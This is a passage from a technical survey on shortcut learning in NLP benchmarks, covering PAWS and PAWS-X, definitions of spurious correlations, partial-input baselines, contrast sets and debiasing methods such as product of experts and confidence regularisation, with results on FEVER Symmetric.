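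Most swaps change the meaning, so recognising a swap is a large part of the task. This requires word order, so a model that can do it does more than count shared words. It may still be unable to judge whether a swap changes the meaning. "Sarah married Thomas" and "Thomas married Sarah", for example, mean the same thing even though the names change places. Accuracy on the swapped pairs that annotators judged to be paraphrases would show whether a model can make this judgement or only recognise swaps. The overall scores for PAWS-Wiki do not separate these pairs from the rest.

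The experiments with automatic labels are consistent with either explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained the models first on the large set whose labels depend only on how the pairs were made, and then on the pairs with human labels.

| Model | PAWS-Wiki accuracy, human labels only | PAWS-Wiki accuracy, automatic labels first |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| BOW | 55.8% | 55.6% |
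| DecAtt | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 67.2% | 81.9% |
| DecAtt with a BiLSTM | 68.6% | 88.8% |
| BiLSTM | 71.1% | 80.8% |
| DIIN | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| BERT | 90.4% | 91.9% |

Learning to distinguish swaps from back translations raised ESIM's accuracy by almost 15 points. The extra data may have taught it how word order affects meaning, or how to recognise which method produced each pair. The table also confirms that context matters, since replacing DecAtt's word representations with those of a BiLSTM raised its score by 11.5 points even without the extra data.

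Sinha and colleagues give another reason for caution. They trained a RoBERTa model from scratch on sentences with shuffled words, then fine-tuned it on PAWS-Wiki with the words in normal order. It scored 89.7%. Since the model had never seen normal word order before fine-tuning, the 49,401 training pairs must have taught it most of what this test requires. It might have learned a good deal of grammar from them, but learning to recognise swapped words would be easier.

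PAWS-QQP does not have this problem, because all its pairs come from swapping, so the method cannot reveal the label. There, BERT gained about 13 of a possible 28 points over the constant answer, a little under half. On PAWS-Wiki it gained 34.6 of a possible 44.2 points, or 78%. Recognising the method could explain some of the difference, but so could PAWS-Wiki's training set, which has four times as many pairs.

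The transfer results fit this explanation too. Adding the 30,397 swapped-only pairs to DIIN's Wikipedia training data raised its AUC-PR by only 0.6 points on PAWS-Wiki but by 12.1 points on PAWS-QQP. To label these pairs correctly, a model has to distinguish swaps that change the meaning from swaps that don't, which is what PAWS-QQP tests. However, the extra pairs also increased the PAWS training data by about 60%, which may have helped by itself.

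Another possible cue is that swapped sentences may be odd. One says that a character called Derek must defeat a vampire assassin to become Slovak. Annotators corrected grammar and coherence, but a grammatical sentence can still be improbable, and most pairs with a swap are non-paraphrases. The researchers randomized the order of the sentences in each pair so that position would not reveal which one was generated, but this does not hide an improbable statement. Back translations of swapped sentences should weaken the cue, because both sentences in such a pair are equally odd and usually mean the same thing. A classifier that reads only one sentence of each pair would show how much of the cue remains, but none of the six models works that way.

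These doubts concern high scores on PAWS from models trained on PAWS. They do not affect the original finding that models trained only on QQP labeled nearly every PAWS pair as paraphrases, because those models could not have learned how PAWS was made.

### PAWS in other languages

*PAWS-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extended the Wikipedia part of PAWS to French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Professional translators received 2,000 development pairs and 2,000 test pairs for each language. They were able to translate more than 98% of them, producing 23,659 pairs across the six languages. The researchers used machine translation for the 49,401 training pairs and kept all the labels from the English data.

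Paraphrases make up 45.4% of the test pairs, so always answering "no" would score 54.6%. *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), a later collection of paraphrase tests, reports 44% for its version of the set, on which always answering "no" would score 56%.

The table shows average accuracy over the six languages. BERT here is a version trained on text in 104 languages.

| Model | Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
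| Always "no" | none | about 55% |
| BOW | PAWS-Wiki translated into the test language | 52.7% |
| ESIM | PAWS-Wiki translated into the test language | 61.7% |
| BERT | English PAWS-Wiki only | 78.6% |
| BERT | PAWS-Wiki translated into the test language | 84.2% |
| BERT | English and all six translations together | 87.2% |

BERT did well in languages for which it had seen no PAWS pairs, so what it learned from the English pairs was not tied to English words. Results were better for French, Spanish and German than for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which differ more from English and are harder to translate by machine. The best score was 90.8% for French and 83.1% for Japanese.

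Translation also weakens the control over shared words. Translators worked on each sentence without seeing its partner, so the same name could appear in two forms. In one German pair, "Slovak" stayed in English in one sentence and became "Slowake" in the other. The Chinese version of another pair leaves the names of three councils in English in one sentence and translates them in the other. A model has to recognise these as the same names as well as follow the word order, and failing at either would lower its score.

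The best BERT model gave the right answer in all seven languages, including English, for 61.7% of the test pairs. It was wrong in every language for 32 pairs. Yang and colleagues found that most of these were difficult or ambiguous, and some had wrong labels or faulty sentences inherited from PAWS. In one pair, the noble title "comes" had turned into a verb in one of the sentences, which no longer made sense.

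## When is a correlation spurious, and what does a failed test prove?

FEVER's give-away phrases and QQP's shared words both predict labels without determining them. But sharing words does make two questions more likely to mean the same thing, whereas "did not" in a claim is no evidence of what Wikipedia says. Researchers disagree about whether to call both correlations spurious. The answer affects what a model should do with each cue and how to interpret a low score on a challenge set.

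### A strict definition

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, count all such correlations as spurious. They argue that in a task requiring language understanding, no single feature of the input, such as the presence of one word, should carry any information about the label. With K labels, each label should have the same probability given any one feature x_i:

p(y | x_i) = 1/K

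They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. In film reviews, for example, "amazing" usually accompanies praise, but a competent reader knows that a reviewer may negate the word or use it sarcastically. A classifier that relies on "amazing" may sort reviews well enough to be useful, but its accuracy is weak evidence that it understands language.

Gardner and colleagues check a dataset against this condition with a standard test of a proportion. If a feature occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences have a given label, then

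z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/2 for two labels and 1/3 for three. The counts below are invented and assume three equally common labels.

| Phrase (invented counts) | Occurrences | In refuted claims | Proportion refuted | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 9.9 |
| in the | 10,000 | 3,600 | 0.36 | 5.7 |
| never juggled | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.0 |

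For "did not", z = (0.80 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667/100) = 0.467/0.047 = 9.9. Anyone who tests thousands of words will find some skewed ones by chance, so the threshold has to be strict. For the 28,000 words in SNLI, Gardner and colleagues divided a significance level of 1% by 28,000, which corresponds to a z of about 5.

"Did not" easily exceeds this threshold, and "never juggled" falls short. "In the" also exceeds it. Its proportion is less than three percentage points above a third, but chance rarely produces even that small a skew in 10,000 occurrences. A ranking by proportion alone would put "in the" last. The z-test measures how certain the skew is, not how much it would help a model. FEVER's training data has unequal numbers of each label, so p₀ would have to be each label's overall share.

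In SNLI, the test flagged many ordinary words, such as "for" and "to" with the neutral label and "there" and "near" with entailment. To see whether such words affect a model, Gardner and colleagues trained ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on SNLI and gave it single words with the other sentence left empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words raised the model's average probability for their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the low-z words did. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

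### Why more data does not remove the skew

Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of how annotators create these correlations. An annotator thinks of examples from an unbiased source, in which a feature occurs equally often with each of two labels. When the feature occurs with the less natural label, the annotator discards the example with probability r and thinks of another. Of 100 examples with the feature, all 50 with the natural label survive, but only 50(1 − r) of the others do. The natural label's share is then

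50 / (50 + 50(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If annotators discarded three out of four supported claims containing "did not" (r = 0.75), 80% of the remaining claims with that phrase would be refuted. FEVER's annotators were negating true sentences rather than discarding claims, but Gardner and colleagues offer the model to describe the outcome, not what people think while writing.

The formula does not include dataset size, so collecting more examples in the same way leaves the skew unchanged and only makes it easier to detect. If r is 0.04, the share is 51%, which gives a z of 0.6 for a word with 1,000 occurrences and 6.5 for a word with 100,000. Using more annotators helps if their habits differ, but not if the habits come from instructions that everyone received, as they partly did in FEVER.

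### Features that matter without settling the answer

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) argues that a correlation between a word and a label is a poor guide to whether the word affects the label. In his toy grammar for restaurant reviews, reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. "Pizza" therefore predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" in "The pizza was delicious" doesn't change the sentiment. Eisenstein considers this kind of correlation the most worth removing, because it will fail wherever people have different tastes.

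The reverse can also happen. Suppose that a dataset contains these four sentences equally often:

- The pizza was delicious. (positive)
- The pizza wasn't delicious. (negative)
- The pizza was disappointing. (negative)
- The pizza wasn't disappointing. (positive)

Every word occurs equally often with both labels, so the data meet the strict condition. But changing "was" to "wasn't", or "delicious" to "disappointing", always reverses the sentiment. A model that ignored these words because they don't predict the label would fail completely. Real data are rarely this balanced, and Eisenstein concludes that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task as well as counts.

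Joshi, Pan and He make a similar distinction in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), using two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that an example with the feature and a given label would lose that label if something else replaced the feature. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the given one. They consider a feature more spurious the less sufficient it is.

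A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for the sentiment, so a model should ignore it. Joshi and colleagues classify both negation and word overlap in NLI as necessary but not sufficient for the label. Removing "not" from "The differential will not grow" can change the label, and so can replacing a word that the two sentences share, so a model that ignores these features cannot do the task.

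### What to ignore and what to qualify

The direction of each feature's effect separates the two biases, although this classification does not. With the evidence fixed, negating a claim swaps SUPPORTS and REFUTES. A model therefore has to use "did not" to determine what the claim asserts, but the phrase favours neither label without the evidence. The model should ignore the correlation between the phrase and REFUTES that appears when the evidence is left out.

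Word overlap is evidence that two questions are paraphrases, though a change in word order can outweigh it. Replacing a shared word with an unrelated one usually makes the questions differ in meaning, and rewriting an unrelated question in the other's words would often make it a paraphrase. A model can reasonably start by treating "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" as similar, as long as it then accounts for the swapped cities.

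An experiment by Joshi and colleagues supports treating overlap this way. They trained RoBERTa on MNLI, then used a mathematical projection to erase information about overlap from its internal representations. Accuracy fell sharply on the difficult cases, such as pairs with high overlap but no entailment. Erasing an irrelevant cue, a "!!" they had planted in the data, had little effect.

The strict definition is still useful as a rule for building tests. Balancing the labels for a phrase, as FEVER Symmetric does in its groups of four, prevents a model from scoring well by using that phrase alone. That doesn't mean the phrase should have no influence on the model's answers.

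Different tests suit the two requirements. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not affect the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse it. Sensitivity tests include replacing the evidence so that it contradicts the claim, and PAWS word swaps that change the meaning. An invariance test for overlap would replace shared words with synonyms and check that the model still predicts "paraphrase".

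### What partial-input baselines can miss

It takes different evidence to show that a dataset allows a shortcut, that a trained model uses it, and that the model lacks the ability being tested. A partial-input baseline that beats a constant answer establishes only that the dataset allows a shortcut. If the baseline does no better than that, the dataset may still allow a shortcut that depends on both parts of the input.

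In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrate this with an artificial version of SNLI. They add one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the two words together give away the label.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
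| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so it doesn't help predict the label by itself. A model given only the code words in one sentence would score 33.3%, the same as a constant answer, while a model given the code words in both could score 100% without using the meaning of either sentence. Lexical overlap in QQP is a similar cue that occurs naturally, since it can be found only by comparing the two questions.

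Feng and colleagues then looked for hidden cues in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1%, compared with about 34% for always choosing the most frequent label. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the examples it had missed with the hypothesis alone. In one of them, the noun "camera" helped the model decide that "The young boy is crying" was a contradiction, because children near cameras were usually smiling in similar training examples. This is a sensible guess about photographs, but the model made it without seeing the rest of the premise.

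### Models that use the evidence although a shortcut exists

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model uses a shortcut just because a baseline does. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this assumption on SNLI examples that a simple model had labelled correctly from either the hypothesis alone or a bag of words. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise by hand so that a different label became correct. For example, they moved a girl on an ox from a green field to the Sahara, which made the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true.

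A rule that reads only the hypothesis would repeat its original answer on the edited examples and be wrong on every one it had previously got right. RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary SNLI data, clearly used the premise, since it got about 73% of the 300 edited examples right. Always giving the same answer would score 33.3%, and a bag-of-words model that saw both sentences scored 16%.

However, the paper's title overstates its results. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by about 18 points from the 91% it had scored on the ordinary test. It scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when the edit turned a neutral example into an entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger attribute some of the errors to strong cues in the hypothesis. Their experiment shows that a model can use both the premise and a cue, so it is useful to ask how much it relies on each.

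*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automates this kind of test by replacing one part of each input, such as the premise, with the same part of another example chosen at random. The two parts are then almost always unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. A model that ignored the replaced part would never change its answer and would score 0%.

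Twelve models changed their answers in 46.9% to 81.8% of cases on MNLI, but in at least 97% of cases on RTE, a smaller NLI dataset. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions, a partial-input baseline did very well, yet models given the full input changed their answers at least 97.6% of the time. The strength of a shortcut in the data was therefore a poor predictor of whether models relied on it.

The PAWS scores, which ranged from 78.7% to 100%, are not evidence against lexical overlap bias, because two random sentences share few words and a model that only counted shared words would correctly answer "not a paraphrase". Elazar and colleagues point out this limitation. Their test detects whether a model ignores one sentence but not whether it compares the two badly.

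### What a low score leaves open

A low score on a challenge set shows that a model gets those examples wrong, but the cause may be a shortcut, a skill the model never learned, or both. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two tests of the same overlap rule, using models trained on MNLI. One test is HANS, and the other consists of MNLI development pairs in which the premise contains more than 80% of the hypothesis's words. The table gives accuracy on the pairs without entailment, where the overlap rule fails.

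| Model or rule | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI pairs with high overlap, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Always "entailment" | 0% | 0% |
| Always "non-entailment" | 100% | 100% |
| BERT | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa, large version | 56.2% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa appears to rely heavily on overlap when tested on HANS and hardly at all when tested on the MNLI pairs. To do well on HANS, a model must understand passive sentences and words such as "probably", which are rare in MNLI, so part of RoBERTa's poor performance there may come from unfamiliar grammar. The MNLI pairs may be too easy, since a model can spot many of the exceptions to the overlap rule by their negations.

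Further training can help show whether a kind of model is capable of the task. For example, BERT improved greatly on PAWS-QQP after training on PAWS pairs, so a limit of the network did not cause its first low score. This does not prove that BERT already had the skill but did not use it, because the new pairs may have taught it the skill.

### Contrast sets and scoring by whole groups

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that dataset makers write slightly altered versions of their test examples, most with a different correct label. An original and its variations form a contrast set. The variations keep most of the original wording and therefore most of its accidental cues, so a model that relies on those cues will tend to repeat its answer. A model is "consistent" on a set only if it gets the original and every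 variation right.

This scoring method can reveal a shortcut that is not visible in ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model answers REFUTES whenever a claim contains "did not", and otherwise labels claims correctly from the evidence. The table shows the answers this model would give for the Magic Johnson group in FEVER Symmetric.

| Claim | Evidence | Correct label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
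| did not play for the Lakers | 13 seasons with the Lakers | REFUTES | REFUTES |
| did not play for the Lakers | only played for the Giants | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |
| played for the Lakers | 13 seasons with the Lakers | SUPPORTS | SUPPORTS |
| played for the Lakers | only played for the Giants | REFUTES | REFUTES |

If a model got three of the four pairs right in every group, it would score 75% on individual pairs but get no group fully right. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on pairs and also get no group fully right. Another model might score 75% on pairs by getting three quarters of the groups entirely right and the rest entirely wrong. For groups of four, an error rate of e on pairs means that between e and 4e of the groups contain an error. RoBERTa scored 78.3% on version 0.2 of FEVER Symmetric, so it could have gotten anywhere from about 13% to 78% of the groups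 fully right.

Contrast sets for IMDb, a collection of positive and negative film reviews, pair each original review with an edited version that has the opposite label. BERT got 93.8% of the original reviews right and 84.2% of the edited ones, but it got both right in only 77.8% of the pairs. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on the reviews taken together and 0% on the pairs. These figures imply that BERT got both reviews wrong in almost no pairs, so it usually failed by giving the same answer before and after the edit, as a model that missed the change would.

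People found the edited reviews about as easy to label as the originals. Gardner and colleagues tested members of their own team who had not written the edits, and these readers scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. Such a check matters even more for group scores, because one wrong label makes the whole group count as wrong. Annotators agreed with 94% of the labels they checked in FEVER Symmetric. If the disagreements were independent, a careful reader would get only about 78% (0.94⁴) of the groups of four fully right.

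A good score on contrast sets is weaker evidence than a bad one. The researchers say contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", because nobody can write every possible variation, and a model may fail on one that was left out.

### Finding shortcuts automatically and testing them by editing

Someone must suspect a shortcut before building a challenge set to test for it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts and then tests whether a model uses the ones it finds. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as short code that returns true or false, so a program can check every pattern on every example. For example, one pattern is true if more than half of the words in the shorter sentence also appear in the other.

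On MNLI, the method produced 625 candidate patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the patterns that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part, then selected the best ten. These included word overlap for entailment and negation words for contradiction, both of which were already known cues.

To find out whether a classifier uses a pattern, GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes it while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the relationship between the sentences is unchanged. The researchers then measure the change in the classifier's probability for the label linked to the pattern:

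Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

A model counts as using a pattern if removing the pattern causes an average drop in the label's probability that is statistically significant and larger than three percentage points. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Removing high word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by about 13 points, and removing negation words lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8.

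The pattern most strongly linked to its label paired "always" or a similar word in the premise with "never" or a similar word in the hypothesis. It multiplied the odds of contradiction by 10 but did not pass the test for either model. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this example supports it only weakly. The average drop was 7.4 points, larger than for two patterns that passed for BERT, and the pattern covers only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm an effect.

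On two sentiment datasets, the method found words such as "excellent" that strongly predicted the label, but none passed the editing test. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the result suggests the classifier responded to the opinion rather than to a particular word for it. Under the arguments of Eisenstein and of Joshi and colleagues, a classifier should behave this way.

The method can only find patterns that a short program can express. When several patterns occur together, the edit removes them all, so the drop may overstate the effect of each one. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

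### How much would any edit change the answer?

*UNMASK* tests whether the average drop differs from zero, but a model may also react to any change in the text. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests models that look for the error in an AI agent's work. It moves one cue while leaving the error in place, and attributes any change in the answer to that cue. This inference is safe only if harmless edits don't change the answer.

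Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show that a failed test often does not prove bias. (Their lead author is not the Yang who led the work on PAWS-X.) When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant.

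They therefore compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. When they increased the share of text changed by harmless paraphrases from 5% to 60%, the share of a smaller model's answers that reversed rose from 6% to 14% on one question about patient care. In a reanalysis of an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect from the targeted edit than from a matching paraphrase, and none of the five involved gender.

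Comparing gender swaps with paraphrases can still detect real effects. When Yang and colleagues asked directly whether the patient was male, swapping the gender reversed 87% of the smaller model's answers, 84 points more than paraphrasing did. They also found a small but clear gender bias when models had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. This bias showed up mainly in the probabilities and rarely changed the answer. A non-significant result does not prove there is no bias, especially with only 100 patient descriptions, as in the reanalysis. Paraphrases that accidentally change the meaning also make the comparison too strict.

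A similar control would strengthen the results from *UNMASK*. Pairs that contain a pattern likely start with a high probability for the linked label, so almost any disturbance could lower it. This probably doesn't explain all of the results, because removing three of the patterns had almost no effect on RoBERTa.

A model that tends to change its answer after any edit would look better on FEVER Symmetric and PAWS, because many of the edits change the correct answer. Suppose a model changes its answer for 60% of claims when new evidence reverses the label, but also for 15% when the evidence is only reworded to the same extent. Some of the 60% is then probably instability, and the 45-point difference is a fairer measure of how well the model follows the evidence.

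## Can a different training method stop a model from using the cue?

Most FEVER training claims that contain "did not" are labeled REFUTES, so in ordinary training a model can lower its loss by answering REFUTES whenever the phrase appears. Several methods try to remove this advantage without new data, usually by giving less weight to examples that can be labeled correctly from the cue alone. They differ in how much someone has to know about the bias beforehand.

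### Weights that balance the phrases

Schuster and colleagues gave each training example i an extra weight αᵢ, which cannot be negative, so that the example counts 1 + αᵢ times. They chose the weights to make every phrase in the claims a poor predictor of the label. For a phrase w and a label c, the bias that remains after weighting is

b(w, c) = (total weight of claims with phrase w and label c) / (total weight of claims with phrase w)

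The weights minimise

Σ_w max_c b(w, c) + λ‖α‖

The first part adds up the share of each phrase's most common label. This sum is lowest when every phrase occurs equally often with all three labels. The second part penalizes large extra weights αᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model then trains as usual, except that each example's loss is multiplied by 1 + αᵢ.

Of every 100 training claims with "did not", about 83 are refuted, 11 are supported and 6 are NEI. Since weights can only go up, balancing this phrase alone would mean counting each supported claim about 7.5 times (83/11) and each NEI claim about 14 times (83/6). Each claim contains many phrases but has only one weight, so the balance is approximate. The weighted proportion of refuted claims still came close to a perfectly balanced 0.33, falling from 0.83 to 0.35 for "did not" and from 0.90 to 0.33 for "yet to".

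This method does not require a list of give-away phrases, but it does require knowing that the cue is a short phrase in the claim. It would miss lexical overlap, which is not a phrase, and it does not directly address facts that a model has memorized.

With these weights, BERT's accuracy on the generated pairs of FEVER Symmetric rose from 58.3% to 61.6%. Always giving the more common label would score 52.9%. BERT's accuracy on FEVER's two-label development data fell from 86.2% to 84.6%, where always giving the same label would score about 50%. ESIM gained 3.4 points on the generated pairs and lost 4.8 on FEVER. BERT's loss on FEVER may have been due to chance. When Schuster and colleagues later trained BERT five times with and without the weights, the weights raised accuracy on the generated pairs by an average of 4.2 points, and accuracy on FEVER was 85.85% without them and 85.95% with them.

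### Training beside a model that knows only the cue

Three groups proposed the next method, product of experts, at about the same time in 2019: Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer; He, Zha and Wang; and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. It uses a bias-only model, which for FEVER is a claim-only classifier. During training, the method multiplies the bias-only model's probabilities p_b by the main model's probabilities p_m and rescales the result to add up to 1:

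p_c(y) = p_b(y) · p_m(y) / Σ_k p_b(k) · p_m(k)

The training loss is −log p_c(correct label), and it changes only the main model. At test time the main model works alone.

Suppose a claim contains "did not", and the bias-only model gives REFUTES a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The main model has learned nothing yet and gives each label a probability of one third, so the combined probabilities equal those of the bias-only model. The "push" in the table is 1 minus the probability of the correct label, and it measures how strongly the example raises the main model's score for that label. Logarithms are natural.

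| Correct label | Ordinary loss | Ordinary push | Product-of-experts loss | Product-of-experts push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUTES | 1.099 | 0.67 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| SUPPORTS | 1.099 | 0.67 | 2.996 | 0.95 |

In ordinary training, the two examples affect the main model equally. With product of experts, the supported claim has 9.5 times as much effect as the refuted one, so the main model learns mostly from claims for which the cue points to the wrong label. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, the combined prediction is the same as the main model's, and training is unchanged.

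The formula also explains why the method tends to lower scores on the original test. The combination fits the data best when it equals the true probability of each label given the claim and the evidence. If the bias-only model is accurate, the main model must then learn

p_m(y) ∝ p(y | claim, evidence) / p(y | claim)

This ratio measures how much the evidence changes the odds. When the evidence is hard to interpret, the ratio is about the same for every label, so the main model scores the labels about equally. In FEVER, predicting REFUTES would still be right for most claims with "did not", but the main model no longer does this by default. Utama and colleagues observed the same trade-off on NLI. When they put the bias-only model back at test time, accuracy on MNLI recovered, but performance on HANS was as poor as it had been before debiasing.

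Training with a bias-only model requires knowing enough about the bias to build that model, such as Utama and colleagues' word-matching classifier for QQP. If the bias-only model captures a different cue from the one causing the bias, training won't discourage the main model from using the cue that matters.

Two variants need the same knowledge. Learned-mixin, also from Clark and colleagues, lets the network learn when to rely on the bias-only model. Debiased focal loss, from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, uses the bias-only model to set a weight directly:

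loss = −(1 − p_b(correct label))^γ · log p_m(correct label)

With γ = 2, the value they used, the refuted claim above has a weight of 0.01 and the supported claim a weight of 0.90. Later papers often test the version with γ = 1 and call it "reweighting", but Schuster and colleagues used a different method.

### Lower confidence instead of lower weight

Making biased examples count for less wastes much of what they could teach. Utama and colleagues proposed confidence regularisation to avoid this. They first train an ordinary BERT model, called the teacher, and record its probabilities p_t for every training example. They then flatten these probabilities according to β, the probability that the bias-only model gives the correct label:

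target(y) = p_t(y)^(1 − β) / Σ_k p_t(k)^(1 − β)

A second BERT model learns to reproduce the flattened probabilities. If β is 0, the teacher's probabilities are unchanged, and as β approaches 1, every label's target approaches one third.

Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.96 and the other two 0.02 each. For a refuted claim with β = 0.90, the target is 0.42 for REFUTES and 0.29 for each of the others. For a supported claim with β = 0.05, the target for SUPPORTS is still 0.95. The second model therefore learns to predict REFUTES for the first claim, but with low confidence. This method preserves more accuracy on the original data than product of experts does.

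Part of the method's benefit is unrelated to bias. On HANS, where a constant answer scores 50%, BERT scored 61.1% and the full method scored 69.1%. Learning from the teacher without any flattening raised the score to 64.4%, which is about 40% of the full method's gain.

The method also needs enough examples that cannot be labeled correctly from the cue alone. In QQP, the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 for more than half of the training pairs, so many of the targets are split nearly evenly between the labels, and the second model learns little from them.

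### When nobody has named the bias

A new dataset may contain cues that nobody has found yet. In a second 2020 paper, Utama and colleagues replaced the hand-built bias-only model with one that finds easy patterns by itself. Their method, which they call self-debiasing, assumes that networks learn simple cues first.

They tested this idea by adding a number code for a label to 30% of MNLI's training examples, with the code correct in between 60% and 90% of those cases. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test examples with correct codes and almost 0% on examples with wrong ones, so it was relying on the code. To get a model that behaves like this on real data, they trained a copy of BERT for several passes over a small random sample, such as 500 pairs for QQP. They chose settings that made this copy label 60% to 70% of the remaining training examples correctly and give over 90% of its answers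 a probability above 0.9. Its probabilities then replace p_b in any of the methods above.

Such a model captures several cues at once and may therefore discount too much of the data. Utama and colleagues added an annealing step, which weakens its influence as training goes on by raising its probabilities to a power that falls steadily:

power at step t = 1 − t(1 − a)/T

Here T is the total number of steps, and a is the power at the final step. They used a = 0.8. When they lowered a to 0 in an experiment with QQP, so that the last stage of training was ordinary, BERT's performance on PAWS returned to its starting level. A model can evidently learn the shortcut late in training as well as early.

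Confidence regularisation worked better on other NLI datasets when the bias was not named. The version aimed at the overlap cue in MNLI lowered accuracy by about half a point on two of four other datasets, while the self-debiased version raised it slightly on all four. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for a separate first stage by building the bias model from the main model's own shallow representations and training both together.

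Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues find hard examples by tracking a simple model's predictions during training. An example is "forgettable" if the model gets it right at some point and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right. They train BERT on all the data, then train it further on only the forgettable examples at a lower learning rate.

With a bag-of-words model, 76,368 of FEVER's 242,911 training examples are forgettable, and the usual cue is reversed in these examples. In the full training set, 16.4% of refuted claims contain one of six words such as "not" or "never", compared with 1.2% of other claims. Among the forgettable examples, the figures are 1.6% and 3.1%. In QQP, duplicates normally share more words than non-duplicates, but among the forgettable pairs the average Jaccard index is almost the same for both, at 0.48 and 0.49.

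The improvement from a second training phase depends partly on which examples it uses. BERT scored 62.9% on HANS before the second phase. It scored 63.6% after a second phase on random examples and 70.5% after one on the same number of forgettable examples.

Interpolated Learning, from Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, changes the representation of an example rather than its weight. A small network, TinyBERT, first learns the task. The examples it gets right form the majority group and those it gets wrong the minority group. For each majority example x, the method picks a random minority example x′ with the same label and blends the two encodings:

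z = (1 − λ) · enc(x) + λ · enc(x′)

Here enc is the main model's encoder, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so x always contributes at least half. For instance, the method might blend "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" with "Telemundo is an English-language television network", a refuted claim without a negation. The blend keeps the label REFUTES but weakens the signal from "did not", so the classifier should rely more on the conflict between claim and evidence that both examples share.

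As with confidence regularisation, a standard technique can produce some of Interpolated Learning's gain. BERT scored 62.4% on HANS, compared with 69.3% for a standard technique that blends random pairs of examples and 75.6% for Interpolated Learning.

*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) also changes the model's representations. Its method, debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), pulls together the representations of examples that have the same label but different biased features. It pushes apart those of examples that have different labels but that a bias-only model represents similarly.

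### How much do the methods help on FEVER?

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the training setups differ, so the table groups results by paper so that each method can be compared with the ordinary BERT from the same paper. Version 1 of FEVER Symmetric contains only the generated pairs. The FEVER scores probably all cover only SUPPORTS and REFUTES, since every ordinary BERT scores close to Schuster and colleagues' two-label result.

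| Paper and method | FEVER development | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant answer | about 50% | 52.9% | 50% |
| *Utama and colleagues* | | | |
| Ordinary BERT | 85.8% | 57.9% | 64.4% |
| Schuster and colleagues' weights | 85.5% | 61.7% | 66.5% |
| Product of experts | 83.3% | 61.7% | 65.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 86.4% | 60.5% | 66.2% |
| *Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues* | | | |
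| Ordinary BERT | 86.1% | 57.7% | 64.7% |
| Forgettable examples | 87.1% | 61.0% | 67.0% |
| *Lyu and colleagues* | | | |
| Ordinary BERT | 87.1% | 56.5% | 63.8% |
| Product of experts | 82.2% | 62.2% | 67.4% |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.3% | 59.7% | 64.8% |
| DCT | 87.1% | 63.3% | 68.5% |

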